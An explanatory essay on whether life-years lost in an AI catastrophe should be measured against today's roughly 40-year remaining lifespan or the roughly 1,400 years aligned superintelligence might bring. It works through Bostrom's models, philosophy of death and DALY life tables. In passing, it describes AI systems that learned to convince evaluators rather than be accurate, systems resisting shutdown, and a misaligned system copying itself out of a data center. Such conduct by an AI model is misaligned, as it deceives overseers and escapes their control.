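# Which lifespan to measure AI catastrophe deaths against: today's life expectancy or the longer lives aligned AI might bring

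## Why a count of AI deaths needs a comparison lifespan

Life-years lost measures how many years of life people lose to a cause of death. Someone who dies today and would otherwise have lived another 30 years loses 30 life-years. Public-health researchers use the measure to compare diseases that kill at different ages. Writers on AI risk have applied it to a catastrophe in which advanced AI kills everyone alive. In that case, the total depends mostly on how long the victims would have lived without the catastrophe.

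In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive now at about 40 years if nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, his figure is about 1,400 years, because medicine might then halt aging. If all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive died, the loss would be about 330 billion life-years on the 40-year figure and 11.5 trillion on the 1,400-year figure. The second total is 35 times the first, although the number of deaths is the same.

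The headcount affects the totals far less than the choice of lifespan does. The US Census Bureau projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026 in *World Population Day* (2026). The French demographic institute INED gives 8.3 billion for the same year in *All countries*, using the medium projection from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The higher figure would change the totals to about 332 billion and 11.6 trillion life-years.

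### AI catastrophe and aligned AI

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills all or most living people. The usual account of how this might happen begins with misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society.

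Misalignment can happen when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no more accurate. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure hurt nobody, but the catastrophe scenarios concern systems capable enough to resist shutdown and pursue an unintended goal against human opposition.

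Killing every human would be hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction from a disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors. People live far apart, and some depend on infrastructure less than others, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to kill all the survivors. Bostrom also thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans.

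Measured in life-years lost among people now alive, a catastrophe that kills most people differs only in degree from one that kills everyone. If it killed 90 percent of people at random, 90 percent of the life-years would be lost, provided the survivors lived as long as they would have anyway. Bostrom similarly suggests reading the probability of doom as the expected fraction of the population that dies. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from here on that everyone dies at once.

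Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what its developers or humanity intend. Alignment alone would not lengthen lives, since even a spam filter could be aligned, so using the longer lifespan also assumes that the AI is powerful enough to transform medicine. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that devises cures for all diseases, regrows the lost neurons of Alzheimer's patients and restores old people to youthful health. Medical or other technology that lets people live far beyond the longest lifespans now observed is called radical life extension, and none exists yet.

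### Whose lives count, and why count years

For someone who gives full weight to every life that might ever exist, the remaining lifespan of today's population hardly matters. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines a donor with $4,500 to give away. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would live another 70 good years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity survives, the future will hold a hundred quadrillion good lives of about 70 years each. The nuclear gift therefore yields 700 expected years of life, ten times as many as the malaria gift. A future that large would contain about 600,000 times as many life-years as the 11.5 trillion at stake for people alive today.

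Many people resist sending the money to the nuclear charity because most of those 700 years would go to people who do not exist and need never exist. This reflects a person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes matter only through what they do for particular people. Thornley traces the appeal of such views to the intuitions that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. People who hold these views typically conclude that, other things equal, nobody has a duty to create extra happy people. Thornley ultimately rejects person-affecting views.

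Defenders of person-affecting views disagree about which people count. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) distinguishes views that consider only people who exist now from views that also consider people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer does harm on the wider view, but on the narrower view it does harm only if some of today's people are still alive when it goes off. The totals of 330 billion and 11.5 trillion follow the narrower view.

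A death toll of 8.2 billion doesn't show whether the victims had 40 years ahead of them or 1,400. Death counts omit this information for ordinary causes too. A commenter on Lewis's estimate noted that an earlier comparison by the Oxford Prioritisation Project had looked only at lives saved, and had probably undervalued the Against Malaria Foundation as a result, since the charity mostly saves children. The child in Thornley's example has 70 years to lose, compared with 40 for the average person alive.

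Life-years are also a rough measure. Anyone who uses them treats death as bad because of the life it takes from the person who dies, and Lewis notes that people who think death is bad for other reasons may discount the total. A plain count of life-years also treats a year of severe illness the same as a year of good health. Health economists often adjust for this with quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), in which a year of poor health counts as less than one.

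### A subtraction between two worlds

The baseline is the remaining lifespan that an analyst assumes the victims had ahead of them without the catastrophe. Life-years lost is the difference between two worlds:

life-years lost = (years people live without the catastrophe) − (years they live with it)

If everyone dies immediately, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the population multiplied by the baseline, so the subtraction is easy to overlook. The subtraction changes the result if the catastrophe happens ten years from now. A person who would have lived another 40 years then loses 30, while a person who would have lived another 1,400 loses 1,390.

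The facts of a catastrophe do not settle how long its victims would otherwise have lived. Two analysts could agree on the date, the cause and the number of dead, yet one could report a loss of 330 billion life-years and the other 11.5 trillion. Both could have calculated correctly from different assumptions about how long people would have lived without the catastrophe. The number of life-years lost is undefined until they specify those assumptions.

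For most causes of death, analysts don't need to specify what the world would be like without that cause. If malaria disappeared, most other things that affect how long people live would stay roughly the same, so an ordinary life table, which lists death rates by age, gives a reasonable estimate of the years each victim lost. Advanced AI is harder because the technology that might kill people might also lengthen their lives. A world without an AI catastrophe could be one where nobody builds superintelligence or one where somebody builds it and it works.

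### The symbols and the running example

Four quantities are enough to state the problem.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Status-quo lifespan: average remaining years for people alive now if nobody builds superintelligence | 40 |
| L1 | Success-case lifespan: average remaining years for people alive now if advanced AI goes well | 1,400 |
| s | Probability, given that no AI catastrophe happens, that people alive now get the success-case lifespan | varies |
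| p | Probability of an AI catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence | varies |

The probabilities p and s rest on different conditions, so s need not equal 1 − p. The probability of a catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence is p. By contrast, s is conditional only on there being no AI catastrophe, which includes worlds where nobody ever builds superintelligence and worlds where it arrives safely but the treatments come too late for most people now living. Someone could consistently put p at 10 percent and s at 20 percent, for instance if they thought superintelligence was fairly safe but unlikely to arrive within most people's lifetimes.

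Each lifespan corresponds to an annual death rate, the chance of dying in a given year. Suppose a person faces the same chance of dying, m, every year regardless of age, and let E stand for the person's expected remaining years. Count the current year as one year of life, even if the person dies during it. With probability 1 − m the person reaches next year in exactly the same position as today, with E years still to expect. So

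E = 1 + (1 − m) × E, which gives E = 1/m.

A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5 percent, gives 40 expected years of life, while a rate of 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07 percent, gives 1,400. Bostrom uses both rates in the paper's formal models.

Real death rates rise steeply with age after childhood, so a constant rate can reproduce the average lifespan but not the pattern of deaths. At a constant 2.5 percent a year, about 5 percent of today's population would still be alive after 120 years, and about 205 million people would die in the first year. INED gives a world death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, or about 64 million deaths a year. The actual figure is much lower because the population is young, with a median age a little over 30. The one-divided-by-m rule also fails for that overall death rate, since 1 divided by 0.0077 is about 130 years, far more than the average remaining lifespan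 of people alive today at present death rates.

### How the question arose

Bostrom raised the question in 2003 in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper on the losses from delaying technological development. It compared an ordinary loss of about 40 years of life per person with the chance that some people now alive might live vastly longer. In 2018 Lewis estimated the loss from extinction using ordinary lifespans, and mentioned possible extremely long lives only among the caveats. In 2019 Carl Shulman argued that such lives could account for most of what is at stake, even for someone who ignores future generations.

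People began actively disputing the question in February 2026, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted about Bostrom's new working paper in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom had now included both lifespans in models of when to launch superintelligence, and concluded that a launch could raise the life expectancy of people alive today even at high levels of risk.

Much of the criticism of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* concerned its exclusion of future people. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected to the paper's focus on people alive today, and to its neglect of what those people want and whether they would consent to the gamble. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit similarly complained that a sum of QALYs omits ordinary wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied there that the person-affecting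 stance might be one component of a more plausible view, but that Bostrom would not endorse it all things considered. In the preface to the forum version, Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread asked why the main analysis gave no probabilities for advances in biotechnology that might greatly extend lives within 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. If such advances are likely, 40 years is too low for L0.

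## First step: fix the decision and the world without the catastrophe

People usually count life-years lost to inform a decision, such as whether to fund a grant or pass a ban. The useful figure is then how many more years people would live if the decision-maker acts. The comparison world is therefore the one the action would bring about in the cases where it prevents a catastrophe. Different ways of preventing the same deaths lead to different worlds, so they can require different baselines.

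### Three ways to prevent the same deaths

Suppose a foundation can pay for alignment research that cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point without changing when superintelligence arrives. If the research prevents the catastrophe, superintelligence arrives on the same date but works instead of killing everyone, and the people it would have killed get the success-case lifespan, L1. On the running figures, the grant adds 14 years of expected life per person (1 percent of 1,400), or about 115 billion life-years across 8.2 billion people. An analyst who used L0 would credit the grant with 0.4 years per person, or 3.3 billion life-years.

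Whether the larger figure of 1,400 years applies depends on how the research prevents deaths. If the research teaches developers to give a system the right goals, they end up with a working system. A test that shows a system is dangerous may leave them with nothing to launch, and people then keep dying at ordinary rates until somebody builds a safer one. For such a test, 1,400 years is too high a baseline, even though the test is safety work. Bostrom models this kind of testing as a launch rule under which developers launch after good results and keep working after bad ones.

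Under a permanent ban on superintelligence, there is no AI catastrophe and no superintelligent medicine, so the people whom the AI would have killed have L0, or 40 more years on average. Bostrom's simplest model has this structure, comparing 40 years of life if superintelligence is never launched with a gamble between 1,400 years and immediate death if it is. The long lives that a ban forgoes count against the ban, but they don't increase the benefit of preventing deaths from AI.

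For people alive now, a long enough delay has the same effect as a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty with no end date. Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. At a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 28 percent of today's population would still be alive after 50 years and 8 percent after 100. Because death rates actually rise with age, hardly anyone would be left after a century, so L0 is close to right for a moratorium of that length.

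A shorter delay gives people some years at ordinary death rates, then a chance of L1 for those still alive. With a ten-year delay and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe at the end of it, the average is about 990 years. But 10 percent is probably too optimistic, because the people an immediate launch would have killed live, by assumption, in worlds where alignment turned out to be hard, and ten more years may not be enough to solve it there. If the risk in those worlds is still 50 percent after the delay, the average falls to about 550 years.

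Death rates might also change during the delay. Bostrom thinks that if they shift sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems slightly short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons, or could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. New drugs would lower death rates more slowly, because they would still have to go through clinical trials and then reach most of the world. Bostrom also imagines an early medical breakthrough that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

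### Whether AI that could kill everyone could also cure aging

For safety research, the case for using the longer lifespan rests on what the AI system would be able to do. To kill every human against human opposition, it would have to outplan governments, do science and engineering that people could not counter, and keep its own hardware running afterward. These abilities are general, so a system that had them could presumably also work out why bodies age and design treatments. If alignment is what prevents the catastrophe, the system still exists and has the same abilities but works for people, so today's death rates are unlikely to last long.

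According to the coherence argument, an analyst who combines a high probability of AI catastrophe with L0 assumes that AI will be capable enough to defeat humanity, but that the same AI, once aligned, will do almost nothing for medicine. The argument concerns only worlds where alignment prevents a catastrophe. The chance of long lives in those worlds may be much higher than s, which is an average that also includes worlds where nobody builds superintelligence.

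The argument fails if something other than alignment prevents the catastrophe. Suppose operators catch a misaligned system copying itself out of a data center and switch it off. If frightened governments then ban its successors, people avoid the catastrophe but are left with L0. If the governments instead let developers try again in ten years, the outcome amounts to a delay.

Weaker AI is a more serious exception. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible might need only an AI system's help in designing a pathogen, and that system could be nowhere near curing aging. If better safeguards prevented the deaths, the world would still have only the weak system, and people would have about 40 years left unless something better came along. But some people would probably survive such an attack, so weak AI could more plausibly cause mass death than extinction. It is also unlikely to be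 the last AI anyone builds, so the people saved by the safeguards would keep some chance of L1.

Aligned AI might also serve only a few people, for example if its developers charged more for the treatments than most people can pay. If a tenth of people alive now got 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, the average would be 176 years, about an eighth of L1. The coherence argument shows at most that the treatments could exist. Who receives them depends on prices and politics, and we can infer little about either from an AI system's ability to kill.

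Finally, destruction may be easier than repair. A pathogen can do its damage in weeks, and its designer need not worry about side effects. A treatment for aging has to be safe for decades, and researchers may need many years to find out whether it is. Even if aligned superintelligence took 20 years to deliver the treatments, 60 percent of people would live to receive them at the constant 2.5 percent death rate, and the average remaining lifespan would still be about 860 years.

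A permanent limit on what medicine can do would matter more. Bostrom also runs the simple model with a success-case life expectancy of only 60 years, which represents a world where aging itself remains untreated. Against that baseline, extinction would take about 490 billion life-years, far closer to the 330 billion on L0 than to the 11.5 trillion on L1. For safety research, L0 is therefore hard to defend if the danger is a misaligned superintelligence, but using the full 1,400 years requires separate evidence about access and how far medicine can go.

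### What a death takes away

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked why death is bad for the person who dies. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, answers that it is bad because it takes away the life the person would have gone on living. Being dead is not itself the misfortune. Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust, but nobody thinks Shakespeare has suffered a greater evil as a result.

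That raises the question of which life to measure the loss against. Keats died in his twenties and Tolstoy at 82, and people generally regard only Keats's death as tragic. Nagel doubts that this makes Tolstoy's loss insignificant. An outside observer can see that humans don't live much past a hundred, but people experience their own future as having no fixed end, so death cuts off goods that might have continued indefinitely. Nagel writes that dying at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived a thousand years, and that as things are "it may just be a more widespread tragedy."

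Nagel leaves open how realistic a possible life must be before its loss counts as a misfortune. On the inside view, a person killed by misaligned AI loses an open-ended future, so even the loss of 1,400 years can count. But the same is true of a person who dies of a heart attack. If the mere possibility of a longer life is enough for its loss to count, that possibility can't justify using L1 for AI deaths and L0 for all other deaths.

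McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), objects that people can imagine terrible futures as easily as good ones, so imagining a good one isn't enough to show that a death was bad. Whether it was bad depends on what would in fact have happened if the person had not died. This is still ambiguous, as when Mort dies of cancer at 30 and the immediate cause is a hemorrhage. He would have lived for a few more painful days without the hemorrhage, but perhaps for decades without the cancer.

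Another of McMahan's examples comes from the charge of the Light Brigade. A soldier named Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer. If Ivan had missed, a second soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer seconds later. Removing only Ivan's shot has the absurd implication that the officer lost just a few seconds of life. McMahan's solution is to remove the whole chain of causes behind the death and imagine what would have happened without it. The officer's chain includes the Crimean War, so removing it also removes the threat from Boris. Dangers unrelated to the chain remain. If a bus kills 29-year-old Joe, and the autopsy reveals a disease that would have killed him within two months, Joe has lost only those two months.

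Suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone by releasing a pathogen. If we take away only the release, the AI still has the same goals and other ways to pursue them, much as Boris still has a gun. The victims have then lost perhaps a few weeks of life. If we take away the misalignment, they live alongside aligned superintelligence and have lost L1. If we take away the decision to build superintelligence, they have lost L0.

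McMahan's rule doesn't settle the choice between L0 and L1, because it removes causes but leaves background conditions in place, and McMahan offers no test for telling them apart. Ivan needed oxygen to fire the shot, for example, but McMahan does not remove the oxygen. Somebody's decision to build the AI is part of the causal chain, which seems to favor L0. But if the existence of powerful AI is a background condition and the misalignment is the cause, the rule gives L1.

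McMahan's footnote in the same paper, which sets aside worlds in which someone halts or reverses aging, does not necessarily rule out L1. McMahan excludes those worlds because they would be too unlike the actual one, but the example there is a person dying of extreme old age in a world where nothing was about to stop aging. McMahan also matches the two worlds only up to the moment of death. A world with aligned superintelligence could closely resemble one with misaligned superintelligence until that moment, and end aging afterward.

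McMahan intends the rule for judging a death in general, such as how much pity it deserves. Doctors deciding whether to prevent Mort's hemorrhage should instead ask what would happen if they broke the causal chain at the point where they can intervene. The same applies to decisions about AI, where different people can intervene at different points. An alignment researcher may be able to change a system's goals, and a legislature may be able to stop anyone from building it. A security team that blocks one attack may delay a catastrophe by only a few weeks.

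McMahan later gave up the search for a single rule. *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) describes how people tend to choose a comparison. They imagine the cause of death completely absent and pick the best future that was realistically open to the person, while changing as little of the past as they can. They are flexible about what counts as realistic. When someone dies at 20 of an incurable genetic disease, people compare the death with a normal lifespan, because medicine sometimes finds cures, but no one compares a road death with a future in which benevolent aliens rescue the victim. Life extension through aligned AI looks more like the undiscovered cure, at least once superintelligence exists. This supports L1 only weakly, because McMahan thinks the way people weigh these criteria against each other reflects psychology more than rationality.

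*The Ethics of Killing* also distinguishes the loss due to a death from a person's overall loss. In one example, a bus kills a 20-year-old who, unknown to anyone, had an aneurysm that would have burst within a week. The accident alone took away at most a week of life. The overall loss is the decades the victim would have had with neither the accident nor the aneurysm, and McMahan attributes that loss to both.

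Aging is like the aneurysm for someone who dies in an AI catastrophe. Measured against L0, the catastrophe takes 40 years from each victim. The victims also lose another 1,360 years they would have had in the success case, but choosing L0 attributes that loss to the failure to cure aging. McMahan makes a similar point about someone who dies shortly before it becomes possible to improve life for everyone. Withholding the improvement would reduce the loss due to the death, but the dead person would be no better off.

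Kai Draper quotes a formula for the comparison from Fred Feldman's book *Confrontations with the Reaper*. The value to a person of a state of affairs, such as dying on a certain day, is the value of the life they would lead if it occurred minus the value of the life they would lead if it did not. Feldman takes the alternative life from the nearest possible world, the one most like the actual world in other respects.

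The answer then depends on how one describes the death. Feldman, quoted in Bergström (2014), compares a death on the way to Europe with the nearest world in which the traveler survives the trip. For the cavalry officer, Feldman uses the description "dies young," which makes the alternative a long life. McMahan objects that this replaces a particular death with a type of death, and that there is no reason to choose "dies young" over "dies before old age" or simply "dies."

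The nearest world without a victim's death depends on whether we describe it as a death at a particular minute, a death from misaligned AI, or (on average) an early death. In the nearest world without a death at that minute, the AI might kill the victim an hour later. To find the nearest world without a death from misaligned AI, we need the smallest change that would have prevented it. Once superintelligence is running, giving it different goals changes history less than removing the industry that built it, which suggests L1. A successful shutdown might be a smaller change still, and would leave people in a world where superintelligence is delayed. If we describe the death as an early one, a world in which the victims reach old age is enough, and L0 fits.

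Ben Bradley, in *Well-Being and Death* (2009), also compares a death with the nearest world in which it does not occur, but he lets the context of the conversation determine which world counts as nearest. A panel considering an alignment grant and a parliament considering a permanent ban could ask how much people would lose in an AI catastrophe and correctly get different answers, L1 for the panel and L0 for the parliament. On Bradley's view, an analyst cannot change the context halfway through a calculation, for example by crediting the ban with preventing losses of 1,400 years per person when the ban would leave people with 40.

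On a rival account, the harm of death doesn't depend on a comparison with an alternative world. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), a critique of McMahan's book, argues that death harms people because they lose the basic powers on which every other human ability depends. That harm is about equally serious however long they would have kept those powers, so the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be the same harm on either baseline. But the critique also grants that when a rescuer can save only one of two people, rescue benefits a person with twenty years ahead more than a person with ten. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe is in the rescuer's position, and still needs to estimate how many years the people saved would have ahead of them.

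### What people have left after the catastrophe

If some people survive the catastrophe, the second term of the subtraction is no longer zero, and the loss per person is

baseline − (share who survive × their average remaining years)

If a tenth of humanity survived and lived another 20 years each, the average over everyone alive before the catastrophe would be 2 years. The loss per person would be 38 years against L0 and 1,398 against L1, so a small share of short-lived survivors hardly changes either result.

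The result changes a great deal if most people survive. Suppose a misaligned AI takes control, leaves everyone alive and provides no new medicine, so that people live out their 40 years. This isn't an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because nobody has died. People lose no life-years measured against L0, but each loses 1,360 years measured against L1, or 97 percent of the loss from extinction. Most people would probably deny both that the takeover is harmless and that it is almost as bad as killing everyone, partly because life-years leave out the loss of freedom and self-government.

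Whether a takeover counts as a loss can depend on the baseline. If the AI killed 90 percent of people and gave the remaining 10 percent 1,400 years each, the average would be 140 years. That is a gain of 100 years per person against L0 and a loss of 1,260 against L1. Both calculations are correct, but the average is a poor guide on its own because it can count an outcome in which more than seven billion people are killed as a gain.

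Some survivors might be worse off than the dead. McMahan holds that death is not bad for someone whose remaining life would not be worth living, such as Mort if only days of agony lay ahead. More years of such a life make things worse. *The Ethics of Killing* uses Jonathan Swift's struldbruggs, who keep aging but never die, to argue that endless life with ordinary aging would be worse than death. Bostrom weights years by quality, but the simple model uses only positive weights, so no life in it is worse than death.

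Negative weights would correct this. Suppose a tenth of people survive for 40 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. They contribute minus 4 years to the average, so the loss rises to 44 years per person against L0 or 1,404 against L1. The change is small because the bad lives are short. But AI that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could presumably keep them alive in misery for as long, so the coherence argument applies to bad outcomes too. If the same tenth suffered for 1,400 years, the loss would be 180 years per person against L0 and 1,540 against L1. A safety measure that turned this outcome into a quick extinction would reduce the loss without saving any lives.

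For the running example, in which nobody survives, the three decisions lead to these baselines:

| Decision | World without the catastrophe | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund safety research that leaves AI's arrival date unchanged | Superintelligence arrives on the same date and works | L1: 1,400 years, or less if treatments are limited or reach only some people |
| Ban superintelligence permanently | Nobody builds superintelligence | L0: 40 years |
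| Delay superintelligence | Ordinary death rates until launch, then a launch that may succeed or fail | Some years at L0's death rate, then a chance of L1 for those still alive |

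## Estimating how long people would live without superintelligence

The usual way to estimate the status-quo lifespan, L0, is to assume that people will keep dying at today's rates. Governments already record deaths by age, so this estimate, unlike one for a world with superintelligent medicine, doesn't require guessing when a treatment for aging might arrive or who could afford it.

Measuring AI deaths against ordinary lifespans also keeps them comparable with deaths from other causes. Health agencies measure the years lost to malaria or heart disease against lives of 80 or 90 years. If an analyst measured AI deaths against lives of 1,400 years but took the malaria figure from published statistics, an AI death would count for many times as much as a malaria death only because the lifespans differed.

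Estimates of L0 also vary much less than estimates of L1. Simple methods put L0 between about 32 and 56 years. L1 could be anywhere from 60 years to 1,400 or more, depending on whether medicine can halt aging.

### Lewis's 32.5 years and Bostrom's 40

Lewis (2018) used today's lifespans to estimate how many years of life extinction would take from people already alive. The world then had 7.6 billion people, and Lewis put their mean age at 38 and worldwide life expectancy at 70.5 years. That leaves 32.5 years each, so if everyone had died then, the loss would have been 247 billion life-years.

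Lewis then assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 a year. Borrowing from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Lewis supposed that a project costing $1 billion a year could cut the century's risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. In the model, a year of spending lowers that year's risk by about 1.3 in a million and saves an expected 330,000 life-years. The mean cost was about $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

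Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because the model includes uncertainty in its inputs, and the enormous costs per life-year in cases where the money achieves very little raise the average. Lewis warned that different assumptions about the spread of the inputs could change the result by a factor of about two. Lewis concluded that, at roughly $10,000 per life-year, reducing extinction risk compares poorly with the best global health programs but well with extra health spending in rich countries.

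Lewis noted as a caveat that some survivors might "enjoy extremely long and happy lives" but did not quantify it, so the 247 billion figure does not include a forecast of medical technology. Accounting for such lives would lower the cost per life-year.

In the comments on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, one reader described a separate model that reached almost the same total. It assumed a population of 9.8 billion in 2050 and a loss of 25 QALYs per death, for a total of 245 billion QALYs. The totals are close partly by luck, because the model's larger population offset its smaller loss per person. Another commenter estimated the cost of AI safety research per life saved and noted that the estimate left out any longer or better lives that aligned AI might bring.

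Bostrom also subtracts an average age from life expectancy at birth. The UN figures are a life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 years. Bostrom's estimate differs from Lewis's mostly because they subtract different ages. Lewis's mean age of 38 looks too high for a population whose median is near 30. But this calculation should use the mean, which is a few years above the median because the old are spread over a wider range of ages than the young. Bostrom therefore subtracts slightly too little.

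Subtracting someone's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates how long they have left, because life expectancy at birth includes people who died younger than they are now. *The Construction of the DALY* (Anand and Reddy, 2019) gives figures for South African men in 2016, whose life expectancy at birth was 60.2 years. Subtraction gives a 40-year-old about 20 more years, but the life table gives 27.6. For people who have outlived the life expectancy at birth, subtraction gives a negative number. Dutch men in the early 1990s had a life expectancy at birth of 74.1 years, according to *How to measure the burden of mortality?* (Bonneux, 2002). Subtraction gives a 75-year-old -0.9 years, but he could expect to live another 8.6.

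The proper method is to take each person's remaining life expectancy at their current age and average it over the population, which gives a higher figure than subtraction does. The errors in Bostrom's estimate of 40 years partly cancel, but the estimate is probably a little low even if death rates never fall.

### Period and cohort life tables

The UN's figure of 73 years comes from a period life table. Demographers take the death rates at every age in a single year and work out how long a newborn would live on average if those rates never changed. But death rates change over a person's lifetime, so a baby born in 2026 who reaches 70 will face the death rates for 70-year-olds in 2096.

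A cohort life table follows everyone born in a given year through the medical advances, wars and pandemics they experience. INED notes that demographers can complete one from records only after the whole generation has died, and until then they have to forecast the rest. According to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*, people born in 1900 lived to an average age of 62, and those born in 1938 to around 80.

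Using a period table for L0 avoids explicitly forecasting technology, but it assumes that medicine, nutrition and public safety will stay as they are today until everyone now alive has died. For a child born this year, that means no progress for most of a century.

An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so it rises by about 9 percent with each year of age. For someone with 40 years left at today's rates, this implies a current risk of about 0.15 percent a year. If death rates at every age fall by 1 percent a year, this person's risk rises by only about 8 percent a year, and their remaining life expectancy increases to about 44 years. If rates fall by 2 percent a year, it increases to about 48. Declines of that size have been common in rich countries over the past half-century, so a cohort version of L0 might be 45 to 50 years.

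Life expectancy does not rise automatically, though. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* (2025) estimates both period and cohort life expectancy. In some western and northeastern states, people born in 2000 can expect to live more than 30 years longer than those born in 1900, but for women in parts of the South, the gain was less than two years.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast lifespans for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 high-income countries. Among women born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years per birth year. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Under all six forecasting methods, the gains fall to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year. The UN's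 2024 projections imply 0.23, half the old pace. No generation in the study is forecast to live to 100 on average.

More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five. Life expectancy rose a lot in earlier generations as child deaths fell, but rich countries now have few left to prevent. Childhood deaths among people born up to 2000 are already known, so this part of the slowdown is not a forecast.

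The rest is less certain. Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are already known, and some predicted lives that were too short. An error of that size could account for 79 percent of the gap between the forecast and the old trend for one method, but only 13 percent for another. When the team recalculated the figures for Switzerland with death rates falling twice as fast as forecast, the average gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52.

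These figures are an approximate upper limit on L0 if medicine keeps improving as it has so far. A woman born in 1995 is about 31, close to the world's median age. In the leading country, she would live to about 107 on the old trend, or 76 more years, and to between 93 and 97 on the six forecasts, or 62 to 66 more years. Most people live in countries with higher death rates, so the average for everyone alive is lower.

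### How health statisticians chose a lifespan

Health statisticians faced a similar choice in the early 1990s, when they began the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by different diseases around the world. The study measures this harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. A disease's total adds the years lost to early death to the healthy years lost to disability. To count the years lost to early death, the statisticians had to decide how long the dead would otherwise have lived.

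Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, compared four main ways of counting the years of life lost when someone dies. They give different answers for a man who dies at 40.

| Method | Comparison lifespan | Years lost by a man who dies at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential years of life lost | A fixed age, such as 65 | 25 |
| Period expected years | Today's death rates in the man's own population | 27.6 in South Africa in 2016 |
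| Cohort expected years | Expected future death rates in the man's own population | Depends on the forecast |
| Standard expected years | One life table for everyone in the world | 47.2 on the study's 2016 table |

A fixed age is simple, but deaths beyond it count as zero years lost. Bonneux notes that in countries with low death rates, more than 80 percent of people die after 65. Period tables avoid that problem but make deaths in poor countries count for less. Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?*, gives Murray's example of two people who die at 40, one in Nairobi and one in London. By local tables, the person in London loses more years, so a lender that allocated money by years lost would favor the English patient over the Kenyan one. Cohort tables have the same drawback and also require forecasts, which Anand and Reddy consider unrealistic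 for a worldwide exercise.

Murray chose the standard method. The first table gave men 80 years at birth and women 82.5, to match Japanese women, who then had the longest national life expectancy in the world. Japan's actual gap between the sexes was about six years, but Murray wanted to exclude the part that came from men's riskier behavior and keep only the biological difference.

For its 2010 round, the study used a new table based on the lowest death rate at each age in any country with more than five million people. An imaginary population with these rates would have a life expectancy of 86.0 years, a figure that rose to 86.6 by the 2016 round. Each of these death rates has occurred somewhere, though no country has all of them at once. WHO's standard table instead uses a forecast of about 92 years at birth, the highest life expectancy that the UN projected for any country in 2050.

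The 2010 table also gave men and women the same lifespan, partly because its designers thought medicine might one day close the gap between them. Anand and Reddy object that the gap is partly genetic and hormonal, that no existing technology can remove it, and that any future one is distant and uncertain. They think the shared table undercounts the years women lose. The dispute over L1 also concerns whether people can lose years that only future medicine could have given them, but the difference there is 1,360 years, compared with about six here.

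A high common standard works well for measuring burden because it gives every death at a given age the same weight. The designers described their table as an "aspiration for healthy lifespan," and the gap between it and actual lifespans includes the effects of poverty as well as disease. The standard is a poor guide to what an intervention achieves. A drug that saves a 40-year-old South African man gives him about 28 more years, rather than the 47 in the standard table, because he still faces South African death rates afterward.

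Fox-Rushby reports a recommendation that cost-effectiveness studies use national life expectancy if death rates are stable and the intervention lasts no more than a year. Otherwise, analysts need a cohort approach or a model of how the population changes. A ban on superintelligence fails both conditions, since it would last for decades while death rates changed. An analyst who wants to know what a ban achieves should therefore try to forecast L0 instead of using today's rates or a reference table.

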